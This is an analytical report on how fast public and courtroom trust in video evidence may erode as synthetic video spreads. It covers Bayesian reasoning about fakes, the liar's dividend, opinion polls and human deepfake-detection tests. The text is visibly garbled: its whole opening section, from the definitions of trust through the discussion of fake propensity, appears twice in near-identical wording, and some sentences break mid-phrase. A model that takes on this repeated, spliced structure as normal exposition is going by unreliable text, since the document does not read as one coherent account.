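# Forecasting how quickly trust in recorded video evidence will erode

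## What trust in video means and how it can be measured

Recorded video evidence is footage that someone offers, in court or in public, as proof that an event took place. It comes from phones, doorbells, police body cameras and news crews, and most people have long trusted it almost as much as seeing the event themselves. Synthetic video, which AI generates in whole or in part, now threatens that trust. The early tools, which spread from the forum site Reddit in 2017, only swapped one face for another and needed many photographs. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) describe a New York Times reporter who gave one of these tools 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt and got a semi-realistic result. By 2025, commercial generators such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could make a whole scene, with speech and background noise,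 from a written description.

A forecast of how fast the public and the courts will stop accepting recordings as proof depends on what counts as trust. People use "trust in video" to mean an opinion, a viewing habit or a legal requirement, and these can change at different speeds and even in different directions.

### Three measures of trust

Stated trust is what people tell pollsters. *Is this real?*, a study of how people and software judge deepfakes (synthetic or AI-altered media that passes for genuine recordings), cites a national survey in which 63% of Americans said that made-up or altered images and videos cause "a great deal of confusion" about current events. That figure is a fair measure of worry, but respondents did not have to judge whether any clip was real, and people can worry that others will be fooled while feeling confident in their own judgment.

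Researchers can measure trust in video through behavior by showing volunteers a mix of genuine and fake clips and calculating the share of genuine clips they call fake. This share can change without a change in stated trust, and vice versa, because viewing habits need not follow opinions. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier work on a "realness bias", a tendency to assume by default that what one sees is authentic. Someone with this bias may tell a pollster that nothing online is believable but still believe the next video they watch.

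Courts have their own standard, authentication, which requires the party offering a recording to show that it is what that party says it is. Judges and rule-making committees, who set this requirement, could tighten it while ordinary viewers still believe nearly everything, or leave it unchanged while jurors grow too wary to be persuaded by an admitted recording. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) expect the larger change to come from jurors becoming better judges of media, with only small adjustments to procedure.

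Video also supports trust in what people say, which none of the three measures capture. The philosopher Regina Rini, whose argument Diamantis and colleagues summarise, calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because people take more care to tell the truth in public when somebody may be filming. Rini argues that if recordings become less credible, a stranger's word will become somewhat less credible too.

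### Why cheap fakes weaken real footage

A genuine recording can become weaker proof without anybody tampering with it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains how. In its odds form it reads:

odds after seeing the clip = odds before × (chance of such a clip if the event happened ÷ chance of such a clip if it did not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the clip is worthless as evidence, because it was just as likely to turn up either way.

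Suppose there is a rumour that a mayor slapped a protester, and that one in ten such rumours is true. If the mayor did it, the chance that a clip surfaces is 0.5. If the mayor did not, the chance that a convincing fake surfaces is 0.001, because making one takes money and skill. Out of 10,000 such rumours, the 1,000 true ones produce 500 clips and the 9,000 false ones produce 9. A viewer who sees a clip should therefore be about 98% sure that the slap happened (500 out of 509).

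Then fakes become cheap to make, and the chance that a convincing clip appears when no slap happened rises to 0.05. The true rumours still produce 500 clips, but the false ones now produce 450. Belief after seeing a clip should be about 53% (500 out of 950), and the likelihood ratio has dropped from 500 to 10. The drop is due entirely to the additional fakes, since the 500 genuine clips have not changed.

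How much this hurts depends on how plausible the event was to begin with. With the same two likelihood ratios, an event that was as likely as not to have happened goes from 99.8% to 91% once a clip appears, which for most purposes is still good enough. An event with a prior of 1% goes from 83% to 9%. So cheap fakes do the most damage to footage of surprising events, and surprising events are the ones for which people most want footage. (The absence of a clip, oddly, means about what it did before. In the mayor's case belief drops from 10% to a little over 5% whether or not fakes are cheap.)

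*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry. It borrows Brian Skyrms's account of signals, in which a signal carries the information that something is true when the signal is more likely if that thing is true than if it is false. The bigger the difference in likelihood, the more information the signal carries. Deepfakes raise the probability of a false positive, a video of something that never occurred, so all videos carry less information than they used to, including genuine ones. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, and some king snakes have nearly the same bands but no venom. Where both live, the bands are a less reliable sign of venom, even though coral snakes are as dangerous as before.

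On this account, a video loses all its value only if the two probabilities are equal. In the example they are far apart, at 0.5 and 0.05, and the clip of the mayor is still the best evidence anyone has. Philosophers disagree about the size of the second probability, and the 0.05 used here is invented.

One reason to expect the chance of being taken in by a fake video to grow is that fakes have become cheaper to make. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) noted that people trusted video partly because faking it was slow and expensive. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that generating a clip now costs less than checking one thoroughly. Diamantis and colleagues point out that the chance can rise because fakes get harder to spot or because there are more of them. It is roughly the probability that a fake circulates multiplied by the probability that viewers miss it. If the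 chance that somebody circulates a fake video of a slap is 0.1 and viewers miss half of such fakes, the chance of being taken in is 0.05.

Harris argues that what weakens video evidence is the propensity for fakes, meaning how likely convincing and relevant fakes are to exist in a given setting. This depends on motive as well as means, since anyone can fake a politician uttering a platitude but hardly anyone would bother. Harris rejects two other explanations. The first is that only the fakes that exist weaken video evidence. Suppose a genuine clip shows a politician using a slur, and the other side was ready to fake the same thing but dropped the plan when the clip came out. No fake exists, yet a viewer who believed the clip came very close to believing a fake. The second is that the mere ability to make fakes is enough. Harris objects that people have always been able to lie, and film studios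 could fake footage long before AI, yet we still learn things from testimony and film.

I find this the most useful version for forecasting, since it implies that the false-positive probability differs from one kind of footage to another.

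## What trust in video means and how it can be measured

Recorded video evidence is footage that someone offers, in court or in public, as proof that an event took place. Phones, doorbells, police body cameras and news crews all produce it, and most people have long trusted it almost as much as seeing the event themselves. Synthetic video, which AI generates in whole or in part, now threatens that trust. The early tools, which spread from Reddit in 2017, only swapped one face for another and needed many photographs. *Deep Fakes*, by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), describes a New York Times reporter who gave one of these tools 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt and got a semi-realistic result. By 2025, commercial generators such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could make a whole scene, with speech and background noise, from a written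 description.

A forecast of how fast the public and the courts will stop accepting recordings as proof depends on what counts as trust. "Trust in video" can mean an opinion, a viewing habit or a legal requirement, and these can change at different speeds and even in different directions.

### Three measures of trust

Stated trust is what people tell pollsters. *Is this real?*, a study of how people and software judge deepfakes (synthetic or AI-altered media that passes for genuine recordings), cites as background a national survey in which 63% of Americans said that made-up or altered images and videos cause "a great deal of confusion" about current events. The figure is a fair measure of worry, but respondents did not have to judge whether any clip was real, and people can worry that others will be fooled while feeling confident that they can spot a fake themselves.

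Rejecting real footage is a behavior, which researchers measure by showing volunteers a mix of genuine and fake clips and recording the share of genuine clips they call fake. Either this share or stated trust can change while the other holds steady, because viewing habits need not follow opinions. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier work on a "realness bias", a tendency to assume that what one sees is authentic. Someone with this bias may tell a pollster that nothing online is believable but still believe the videos she watches.

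In court, the party that offers a recording must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Judges and rule-making committees set this requirement, and they could tighten it while ordinary viewers still believe nearly everything, or leave it unchanged while jurors become too wary to be persuaded by any recording the court admits. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) expect procedure to change only slightly and jurors to change more, by becoming better judges of media.

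Video also supports trust in what people say, an effect that all three measures miss. The philosopher Regina Rini, whose argument Diamantis and colleagues summarise, calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because people take more care to tell the truth in public when somebody may be filming. If recordings become less convincing, Rini argues, a stranger's word becomes less convincing too.

### Why cheap fakes weaken real footage

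A genuine recording can become weaker proof without anybody tampering with it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains how. In its odds form it reads:

odds after seeing the clip = odds before × (chance of such a clip if the event happened ÷ chance of such a clip if it did not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the clip is worthless as evidence, because it was just as likely to turn up either way.

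Suppose there is a rumour that a mayor slapped a protester, and that one in ten such rumours is true. If the mayor did it, a clip surfaces with probability 0.5. If not, a convincing fake surfaces with probability only 0.001, because making one takes money and skill. Out of 10,000 such rumours, the 1,000 true ones produce 500 clips and the 9,000 false ones produce 9. A viewer who sees a clip should therefore be about 98% sure that the slap happened (500 out of 509).

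Then fakes become easy to make, and the chance that a convincing clip appears when no slap happened rises to 0.05. The true rumours still produce 500 clips, but the false ones now produce 450. Someone who sees a clip should be about 53% confident that the slap happened (500 out of 950), and the likelihood ratio has dropped from 500 to 10. The genuine clips are unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from the added fakes.

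How much this hurts depends on how plausible the event was to begin with. With the same two likelihood ratios, belief in an event that was as likely as not goes from 99.8% to 91% once a clip appears, which for most purposes is still good enough. For an event with a prior of 1% it goes from 83% to 9%. So cheap fakes do the most damage to footage of surprising events, and surprising events are the ones for which people most want footage. (The absence of a clip, oddly, means about what it did before. In the mayor's case belief drops from 10% to a little over 5% whether or not fakes are cheap.)

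Don Fallis (2021) gave this idea its best-known form in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, using Brian Skyrms's account of signals. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is true when the signal is more likely if the thing is true than if it is false. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. Deepfakes raise the probability of a false positive, a video of something that never occurred, so all videos carry less information than they used to, including genuine ones. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains Fallis's favourite comparison. Coral snakes are venomous and have a distinctive colouring, which some non-venomous king snakes nearly match. Where both live, the colouring is a less reliable sign of venom, even though coral snakes are no less dangerous.

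On this account, a video loses all its value as evidence only if the two probabilities are equal. At 0.5 and 0.05 they are far apart, so the clip of the mayor is still good evidence. Philosophers disagree mainly about the size of the second probability, and the 0.05 in this example is invented.

One reason to expect the chance of a convincing fake to grow is that fakes have become cheaper to make. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) said people trusted video partly because faking it was slow and expensive. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), generating a clip now costs less than checking one thoroughly. Diamantis and colleagues point out that the chance can rise both because fakes get harder to spot and because there are more of them. The two effects roughly multiply. If the chance that somebody circulates a fake video of a slap is 0.1 and viewers miss half of such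 fakes, the chance of a convincing fake is 0.05.

Harris argues that video evidence is weakened by the propensity for fakes, meaning how likely convincing and relevant fakes are to exist in a given setting. This depends on motive as well as means. Anyone can fake a clip of a politician uttering a platitude, for example, but hardly anyone would bother. Video evidence can be weakened even when no fake exists. Suppose a genuine clip shows a politician using a slur, and the other side had been about to fake the same thing but dropped the plan when the real clip came out. A viewer who believes the genuine clip could very easily have been believing a fake. The mere ability to make fakes is too broad an explanation, because people have always been able to lie and film studios could fake footage long before AI, yet we still learn things from testimony and film.

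This version is the most useful for forecasting because it gives each kind of footage its own false-positive probability. Clips that show a scandal or would win a lawsuit should lose value well before clips of a family wedding.

Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, grant that false positives may become more common but hold that the threat might still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues from social norms. Photographs have long been easy to manipulate, but people kept trusting documentary photographers because the profession punished manipulation. The same could happen with video. Diamantis and colleagues answer that the people who bring recordings to court are mostly not professionals, may never have heard of the norms, and have strong reasons to break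 them if nobody can catch them. That seems right about litigants, but it applies much less to a news organisation with a reputation to lose. A viewer who gets the mayor's clip from such an organisation can reasonably use a number far below 0.05.

### Measuring what viewers do

Bayes' rule describes what people ought to believe, and researchers use viewing tests to find out what people do believe. Viewers can mistake fake clips for real ones or real clips for fake ones, so researchers need two measures to interpret the results. The hit rate is the share of fake clips that viewers call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips that they call fake. A skepticism shift is a rise in the false alarm rate over time.

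Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell the two categories apart from their tendency to favor one answer. Both of its measures use the function z, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). A d′ of 0 means viewers do no better than guessing. The criterion, c, is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is positive when viewers lean toward answering "real" and negative when they lean toward "fake".

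Here are three invented groups of viewers, each of whom sees 100 real clips and 100 fakes.

| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 20% | 75% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Warier viewers, same fakes | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Better fakes, equally wary viewers | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

The warier viewers are exactly as accurate as the starting group, because they catch ten more fakes but reject ten more real clips. Anyone tracking only accuracy would miss this change, even though the share of genuine recordings that viewers reject has risen by half. In the group facing better fakes, accuracy falls by ten points without any increase in skepticism, since viewers still reject real clips at the same rate as before.

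That last row also shows why c cannot replace the false alarm rate. Only the quality of the fakes changed, but c jumps to +0.42, as if the viewers had become more trusting. Real tests show a similar pattern. In *DF26* (2026), accuracy on real clips was between 72.8% and 76.0% across three collections, while accuracy on fakes was 52.6% on one collection and around 70% or higher on the other two.

Comparing studies takes care because researchers define a hit differently. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) treats "authentic" as the positive answer, so its false positives are fakes that people accepted. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a hit is a true item that people believe, and a false alarm is a false item that they believe. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* gives c the opposite sign, with negative values for a lean toward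 "true". Combining the "false alarm rates" from these papers in one column would mix measures of gullibility with measures of suspicion.

The mix of clips also matters. Laboratory tests often use about as many fakes as real clips, but most people see a different mix. Suppose 5% of the clips in someone's feed are fake and she judges them at the starting group's rates. Of every 1,000 clips, she correctly identifies 35 fakes and wrongly calls 190 real clips fake, so 84% of the clips she calls fake are real. At the warier group's rates, she would catch five more fakes but wrongly reject 95 more real clips.

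### The liar's dividend

Suspicion of this kind helps anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend in an article first posted as a draft in July 2018. Most of the harms they list come from people believing fakes, but this one comes from people doubting real footage. A person caught on camera can release doctored footage that seems to contradict the recording, but someone may expose the forgery. The person can also just claim that the recording is a deepfake, which requires no technology. Chesney and Citron add that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked accept the excuse more readily.

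In the example, the guilty mayor has to persuade voters that convincing clips of slaps that never happened are common. If voters put the chance of such a clip at 0.001, the denial is hopeless. If they put it at 0.05, they are only 53% sure the slap happened, and the mayor may survive. The outcome depends on the voters' estimate, which can be wrong. A guilty mayor therefore benefits when the public thinks such fakes are common while they are still rare.

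### Justified loss of trust and excess doubt

Some loss of trust is justified. Video becomes weaker proof when fakes become easy to make, so a viewer whose belief in the slap falls from 98% to 53% has made no mistake. A forecast that counted every such fall as damage to public reasoning would be misleading. Excess doubt, by contrast, is the rejection of real footage when other evidence supports it.

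The same example gives a way to tell them apart. A bystander's account that is five times likelier if the slap happened than if it did not should raise belief from 53% to 85%. Phone records that put the mayor at the scene, with a ratio of 4, should then raise it to 96%, provided that the three pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who still dismisses the clip at that point because anything can be faked these days is doubting to excess. Someone who treats the clip as worthless from the start and stays at the original 10% is also doubting to excess, since even a ratio of 10 is real evidence.

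Harris draws a similar philosophical distinction between the evidence and the viewer. Knowledge requires a true belief and also warrant, which is whatever separates knowing from happening to be right. Fakes can reduce the warrant that a genuine video provides. They can also make viewers reluctant to believe anything, so they miss truths that the evidence would have supported.

A rising false alarm rate in a viewing test could reflect either. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how suspicious a viewer should be. If 5% of the clips people see are fake, those with a d′ of 1.37 who want only to be right as often as possible should call just 0.2% or so of real clips fake, because real clips that look a little odd are still far more common than fakes. That rate rises to about 4.5% if 20% of clips are fake, and to about 25% if half are. The warier group's 30% false alarm rate would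 therefore be only slightly too high in a test where half the clips were fake, but far too high in an ordinary feed, where fakes are much rarer.

These benchmarks treat the two mistakes as equally bad, but often one is worse. A juror who fears convicting an innocent person on a forged clip has good reason to require stronger proof that the prosecution's footage is genuine. Diamantis and colleagues argue that general distrust of digital media "might not be an overreaction" if (1) fakes are indistinguishable from genuine media, plentiful and free to make, and (2) the setting is a courtroom, where the parties have strong reasons to deceive and little reason to trust each other. The case for general distrust is weaker outside court, and how much weaker depends on the share of fakes in what people watch. That share is much harder to establish than the share in a laboratory test, which the researcher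 chooses.

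## What surveys say about trust in video

Stated trust is the easiest of the three measures to collect, and pollsters have collected a lot of data on it. Most people say they worry about telling real from fake online, and this worry grew slowly between 2022 and 2025. Estimates of how many people think they could spot a fake vary widely. But most survey questions group video with text and pictures or cover online news in general, and none of those below measures whether people still accept a recording as proof that something happened.

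### Independent surveys

The longest series is the annual poll of online news audiences by Oxford University's Reuters Institute. *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) covers 48 markets on six continents. In that survey, 58% of respondents agreed that they worry about what is real and what is fake in online news, 4 percentage points more than in 2022.

The question is broad enough that people who fear deepfakes and people who think newspapers lie about immigration will both agree with the statement. The Institute warns, citing research from 2017, that such concern often comes from stories people disagree with or from perceived bias rather than from invented material. Respondents named online influencers (47%) and national politicians (47%) as the biggest sources of false or misleading information, and 32% named journalists. Politicians can mislead people without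 faking footage, so these answers are weak evidence about trust in video.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults between 9 and 15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). It asked how confident they were that they could tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. Only 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% were somewhat confident, and 53% were not too or not at all confident. Yet 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell.

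Pew also let people describe the risks of AI in their own words. Of the 57% who rated those risks as high, 18% gave damage to accurate information as their main reason, a category that includes difficulty telling what is real. That is about one American adult in ten. More people (27% of those who rated the risks as high) mentioned the loss of human skills and connections. Most people agree that fakes are a problem when a pollster brings them up, but far fewer raise the subject themselves.

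From 14 to 20 November 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults about their "ability to recognize AI-generated videos when you see them". According to *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, 71% were at least somewhat confident, including 11% who were completely confident. A few months earlier, Verasight had asked 1,509 US adults whether they could tell if "text, images, or video" came from AI. According to *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% were at least somewhat confident, 34% were not, and 10% were unsure.

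Pew's figure for the same level of confidence, adding its top groups together, is 47%. Americans' confidence almost certainly did not rise by 24 points in five months, although the three polls' figures were 47% in June, 57% in August and 71% in November. The subject changed from all media to video alone, and the answer scales differ. Verasight's summer poll offered "not sure" as an answer, while its November poll had five steps, three of which count as confident.

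### Polls by companies that sell protection

Several companies that sell identity checks or security software commission polls. They have an interest in alarming results, and they tend to ask about deepfakes and fraud together.

iProov, which sells biometric identity verification, commissioned a survey of 2,000 consumers in the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026. In iProov's *74% of respondents would switch banks for deepfake protection* (2026), the company announced that 48% now question the authenticity of "almost everything" they encounter online. This is the nearest any of these polls comes to measuring general doubt. But "almost everything" takes in emails, product reviews and dating profiles as well as video, and a person can question something for a second before believing it. The headline about switching banks gives a fair idea of why iProov ran the survey, and the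 company describes its own brochure, *The Great Trust Recession* (2026), as promotional.

The security software company Malwarebytes polled 1,500 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that 85% said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content, up from 66% in 2025. That would be a large change for one year, but without the question's wording and the make-up of the 2025 sample, it is unclear how much of the rise reflects a change of opinion. The poll was also mainly about scams, including cloned voices and fake messages.

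Jumio, another identity-checking company, has run its poll four times. Biometric Update's *Prevalence of fraud-as-a-service models eroding online trust at speed* describes the latest, which covered 8,001 adults split equally between the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Jumio found growing skepticism about everything online and a fear that AI-powered fraud is now a greater threat to people than traditional identity theft.

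The table below compares the polls that asked people, in different ways, whether they can tell real from AI-made content. It includes an earlier iProov survey, described in Biometric Update's *Only 0.1% of people can tell a deepfake, says iProov*.

| Poll | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 (Kennedy and colleagues) | 5,023 in the US | Pictures, videos and text | 47% at least somewhat confident |
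| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 in the US | Text, images or video | 57% at least somewhat confident |
| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 in the US | Video | 71% at least somewhat confident |
| iProov, 2025 (Biometric Update) | 2,000 in the UK and US | Deepfakes | About 60% confident |
| Malwarebytes, 2026 (Help Net Security) | 1,500 in five countries | AI-generated content | 85% say they cannot tell |

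These polls probably don't all measure the same belief. If 85% of people thought they could not tell, about 15% would feel confident, but every other poll in the table found at least three times that share. Some of the gap may come from differences in date and country, and some probably comes from differences in the questions. I would give Pew's poll the most weight, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing random home addresses and has nothing to sell.

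Thornton writes in *We Don't Trust Anything We See Online Anymore. AI Did That* that the Reuters Institute found that trust in online visual media fell from 62% to 31% in two years. But Thornton gives no title or link for the study, and the key findings of the Institute's 2025 report include nothing like it.

### Change from year to year

A forecast needs a rate of change, and for that pollsters must ask the same question at least twice. A question about video that a pollster has repeated in the same words in different years does not seem to exist yet. The nearest substitutes are these:

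| Measure | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about real and fake in online news, all markets | 54% (2022) to 58% (2025) | +1.3 |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) to 50% (2025) | +3.3 |
| The same measure since 2023 | 52% (2023) to 50% (2025) | −1 |
| Cannot tell real from AI-generated content, Malwarebytes | 66% (2025) to 85% (2026) | +19 |

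The estimates range from a slight fall to a rise of 19 points a year, so a single row could be used to argue that trust is collapsing (the last row) or that nothing is happening (the row above it). The Malwarebytes rate cannot continue, since one more year of it would take the share above 100%.

Pew's question about concern over AI has the best record, with five yearly readings. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that since, even though the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. If attitudes to video behave the same way, they may barely move for years and then shift a great deal in one. A forecaster who averaged the change over the whole period would then get both the timing and the speed wrong.

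Sampling error also makes slow change hard to detect. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points for one survey, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by about 2.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Two polls the size of Verasight's would have to differ by about 4.5 points. If doubt about video grew as slowly as worry about online news has, Verasight would need more than three years to detect it.

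The surveys give a rough starting level for stated trust in video but little evidence of how fast it is changing. Any forecast has to estimate that rate from survey questions about other things, which is a good reason for wide ranges.

### Worry is a poor guide to what people will reject

Even a reliable trend in worry would be only loosely connected to trust, because a person can think the internet is full of fakes and still trust the evening news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 73% of respondents in its African markets worried about what is real and what is fake in online news, a share equalled only in the United States. But 68% of Nigerians and 65% of Kenyans in the same survey said they trusted the news, among the highest figures anywhere. The African samples consist of fairly educated English speakers, so the levels are not comparable with Europe's, but the same samples gave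 both answers.

Despite this worry, the share of people who watch news video on social media rose from 52% in 2020 to 65% in 2025. If worry had turned into distrust of video, one might have expected that share to fall or level off. This is weak evidence, since people watch plenty of things they don't believe, and platforms were promoting video throughout the period.

Questions about confidence have a different problem. Pew and Verasight asked people to guess their own sensitivity, the signal detection term for how well they can separate real from fake, but not which way they lean when unsure. Two people could both tell Pew that they are "not at all confident", even if one believes whatever she sees and the other dismisses any clip that surprises him. The poll would put them in the same group despite their very different false alarm rates.

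iProov's 48% is at least about doubt, and it can be set against a viewing test. Suppose that everyone who claims to question almost everything did reject almost every real clip. Then the false alarm rate would be close to 48% even if everybody else believed every real clip they saw. In *DF26*, the test described earlier, viewers called between 24% and 27% of real clips fake, and they knew that fakes were in the mix, which people scrolling through a feed usually don't. The two groups of people are different, so this is no proof, but it suggests that many of those who say they doubt everything do not act on it.

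People's responses to their suspicions support the same conclusion. When the Reuters Institute asked where respondents would first go to check something that might be false, 38% chose a news outlet they trust, 35% an official source, 25% a fact-checker and only 14% social media. People who check a clip this way may well end up accepting it. Malwarebytes found that many people now share less about themselves online, but relatively few had taken specific precautions such as agreeing on a family code word. After a call in which AI imitated a familiar voice, one respondent became more careful with unknown numbers and stopped trusting voice messages straight away, but this change was limited to the kind of recording that had fooled them.

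### Differences by age and country

Younger adults seem to be more confident than older ones that they can identify AI-generated images and videos. The Nation (2026) reports that a majority of Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident they could do so, and that this confidence was especially common among people aged 18 to 34. iProov's 2025 survey found young people overconfident. Pew did not publish an age breakdown for its question on recognizing AI content, but it found that 62% of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about AI, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. A smaller share of the younger group was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (47% against 56%).

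I doubt the surveys show that trust in video will hold up better among the young. Viewers who are confident they can spot fakes could be more willing to believe a clip that looks fine, or quicker to dismiss a real one as AI. Training in how to use the news also has mixed effects. The Reuters Institute found that 36% of people under 35 had received some, about twice the share among older people. Those with training trusted the news slightly more than others, but were also more likely to see social and video networks as a major threat (83% against 74%).

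Worry about telling real news from fake varies much more between countries than it has over time. In the United States, 73% of respondents were worried, compared with 54% in Europe as a whole and 46% in Western Europe. The 27-point gap between the United States and Western Europe is nearly seven times the worldwide increase since 2022. People in all these places can use much the same video generators, so the technology cannot explain most of the gap. Politics probably explains more of it. The American fieldwork overlapped with the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, and 57% of Americans named national politicians as the biggest threat, 10 points above the worldwide figure.

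### Trust in news was already falling

Any decline in trust in video will add to an earlier decline in trust in news. Between 2015 and 2025, trust in news fell by 16 points in the United Kingdom and 15 in Germany. According to the Reuters Institute, trust in both countries rose briefly at the start of the COVID pandemic and has been largely stable since. Most of the loss therefore came before people could generate realistic video from a text prompt.

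People had other reasons for distrust. In 2025 the most common complaint was that news organisations push their own agenda instead of presenting the evidence in a balanced way. The Institute had already studied reasons for distrust in *Bias, Bullshit and Lies*, which analysed thousands of written answers from nine countries to its 2017 survey. Changes in where people get their news may also matter. *The link between changing news use and trust*, by Fletcher, Andı and colleagues, examined how these changes relate to trust in news across 46 countries over time.

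Trust in news since then has not simply followed the spread of AI either. Across all markets, it stayed at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while AI images became common and the first good video generators appeared. It then fell to 37%, the lowest since 2015, according to UNN's *Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level in a decade*, which passes on the BBC's account of the Institute's 2026 report. The British figure fell five points in a year to 30%. Better synthetic video could have contributed to the fall, but so could politics or the continuing move from news organisations to social media, and a single year's figure isn't enough to separate these possible causes.

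A pollster could begin to separate declining trust in recordings from declining trust in news by asking the same people about both every year. If trust in recordings fell by five points while trust in news fell by three, the extra two points would be a first estimate of the decline specific to video. The estimate would be rough because the two kinds of trust affect each other. A news organisation's name makes a clip more credible only to viewers who trust the organisation, so as trust in news declines, genuine footage becomes somewhat less convincing even if the number of fakes stays the same.

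## How well people tell real video from synthetic video

Viewing tests measure people's ability to spot fakes, whereas polls measure their confidence in it. Before generators could make a whole scene from a written description, most tests used face swaps. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary viewers were about as accurate on face swaps as the best detection software of the time, though people and software made different mistakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. That average covers pictures, sound and text as well as video. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover only video, use much better generators, and report accuracy on real and fake clips separately.

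### New generators against older fakes

The cleanest comparison of old and new fakes is the human study in *DF26*. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions, judging 30 clips as real or fake in each. The clips were silent and five seconds long, and volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. Half were fake, but volunteers were not told the proportion. *DF26* did not record identities, but estimates from the timing of the sessions that about 118 people took part, some more than once.

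Each session mixed five real and five fake clips from each of three collections. DF26 clips show one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and the fakes come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The CelebDF++ fakes are face swaps and animated faces made with older methods, and the DeepSpeak v2 fakes are face swaps, lip-synced clips and talking avatars. The same people judged all three collections in one sitting, so differences in results between collections should come from the clips, not the viewers.

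Volunteers caught 74.5% of the CelebDF++ fakes and 69.8% of the DeepSpeak fakes, but only 52.6% of the DF26 fakes. Their accuracy on real clips hardly varied, so the newer fakes fooled more people without making them more suspicious of real footage.

Volunteers had some ability to tell real clips from fake ones in *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, compared with 24.0% of the real ones. Someone who saw no difference would call both kinds fake equally often, so the chance level for the fakes was 24%, not 50%. The paper is therefore too pessimistic when it describes 52.6% as barely above chance. Over real and fake clips together, the volunteers were right about 64% of the time.

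One generator did reach the 24% floor. Volunteers caught only 27 of the 107 clips (25.2%) that LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, made from still pictures. Volunteers also mistook 24.0% of real clips for fakes, so the generated clips passed as real about as often as real footage did. The d′ is about 0.04, which means volunteers had essentially no ability to tell the two apart. The generated and real clips were well matched, because the generator started from the first frames of the same real clips. With only 107 answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

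Results for the other generators varied a great deal. Volunteers caught 47.5% of the clips from Google's Veo 3.1 and 58.5% of those from Kling 3.0, but over 75% of those from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6. Grok Imagine had the highest score of the seven on a public leaderboard of video quality and was also the easiest to catch, so a video that people like to look at need not resemble ordinary footage. Some old methods held up well, too. Volunteers caught 97.1% of the clips from one face-animation method in CelebDF++ but only 41.7% of those from a face-swapping method called HifiFace. An average for "new generators" therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. (The counts for the individual DF26 generators add up to 51.1%, slightly below the reported 52.6%. The difference is too small to change any conclusion here.)

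### Other tests of recent generators

*The Turing Reel*, published by Runway in January 2026, tested Gen-4.5, a video generator that Runway sells. Each of the 1,043 participants watched ten real clips from a stock-footage library and ten clips that Gen-4.5 had made from the first frames of real ones. Runway generated each clip once and discarded none. Participants were right 57.1% of the time, with 58.0% on real clips and 56.1% on generated ones. The false alarm rate was therefore 42.0%, far above the 24.0% in DF26. One possible reason is that professional stock footage is so polished that it looks artificial.

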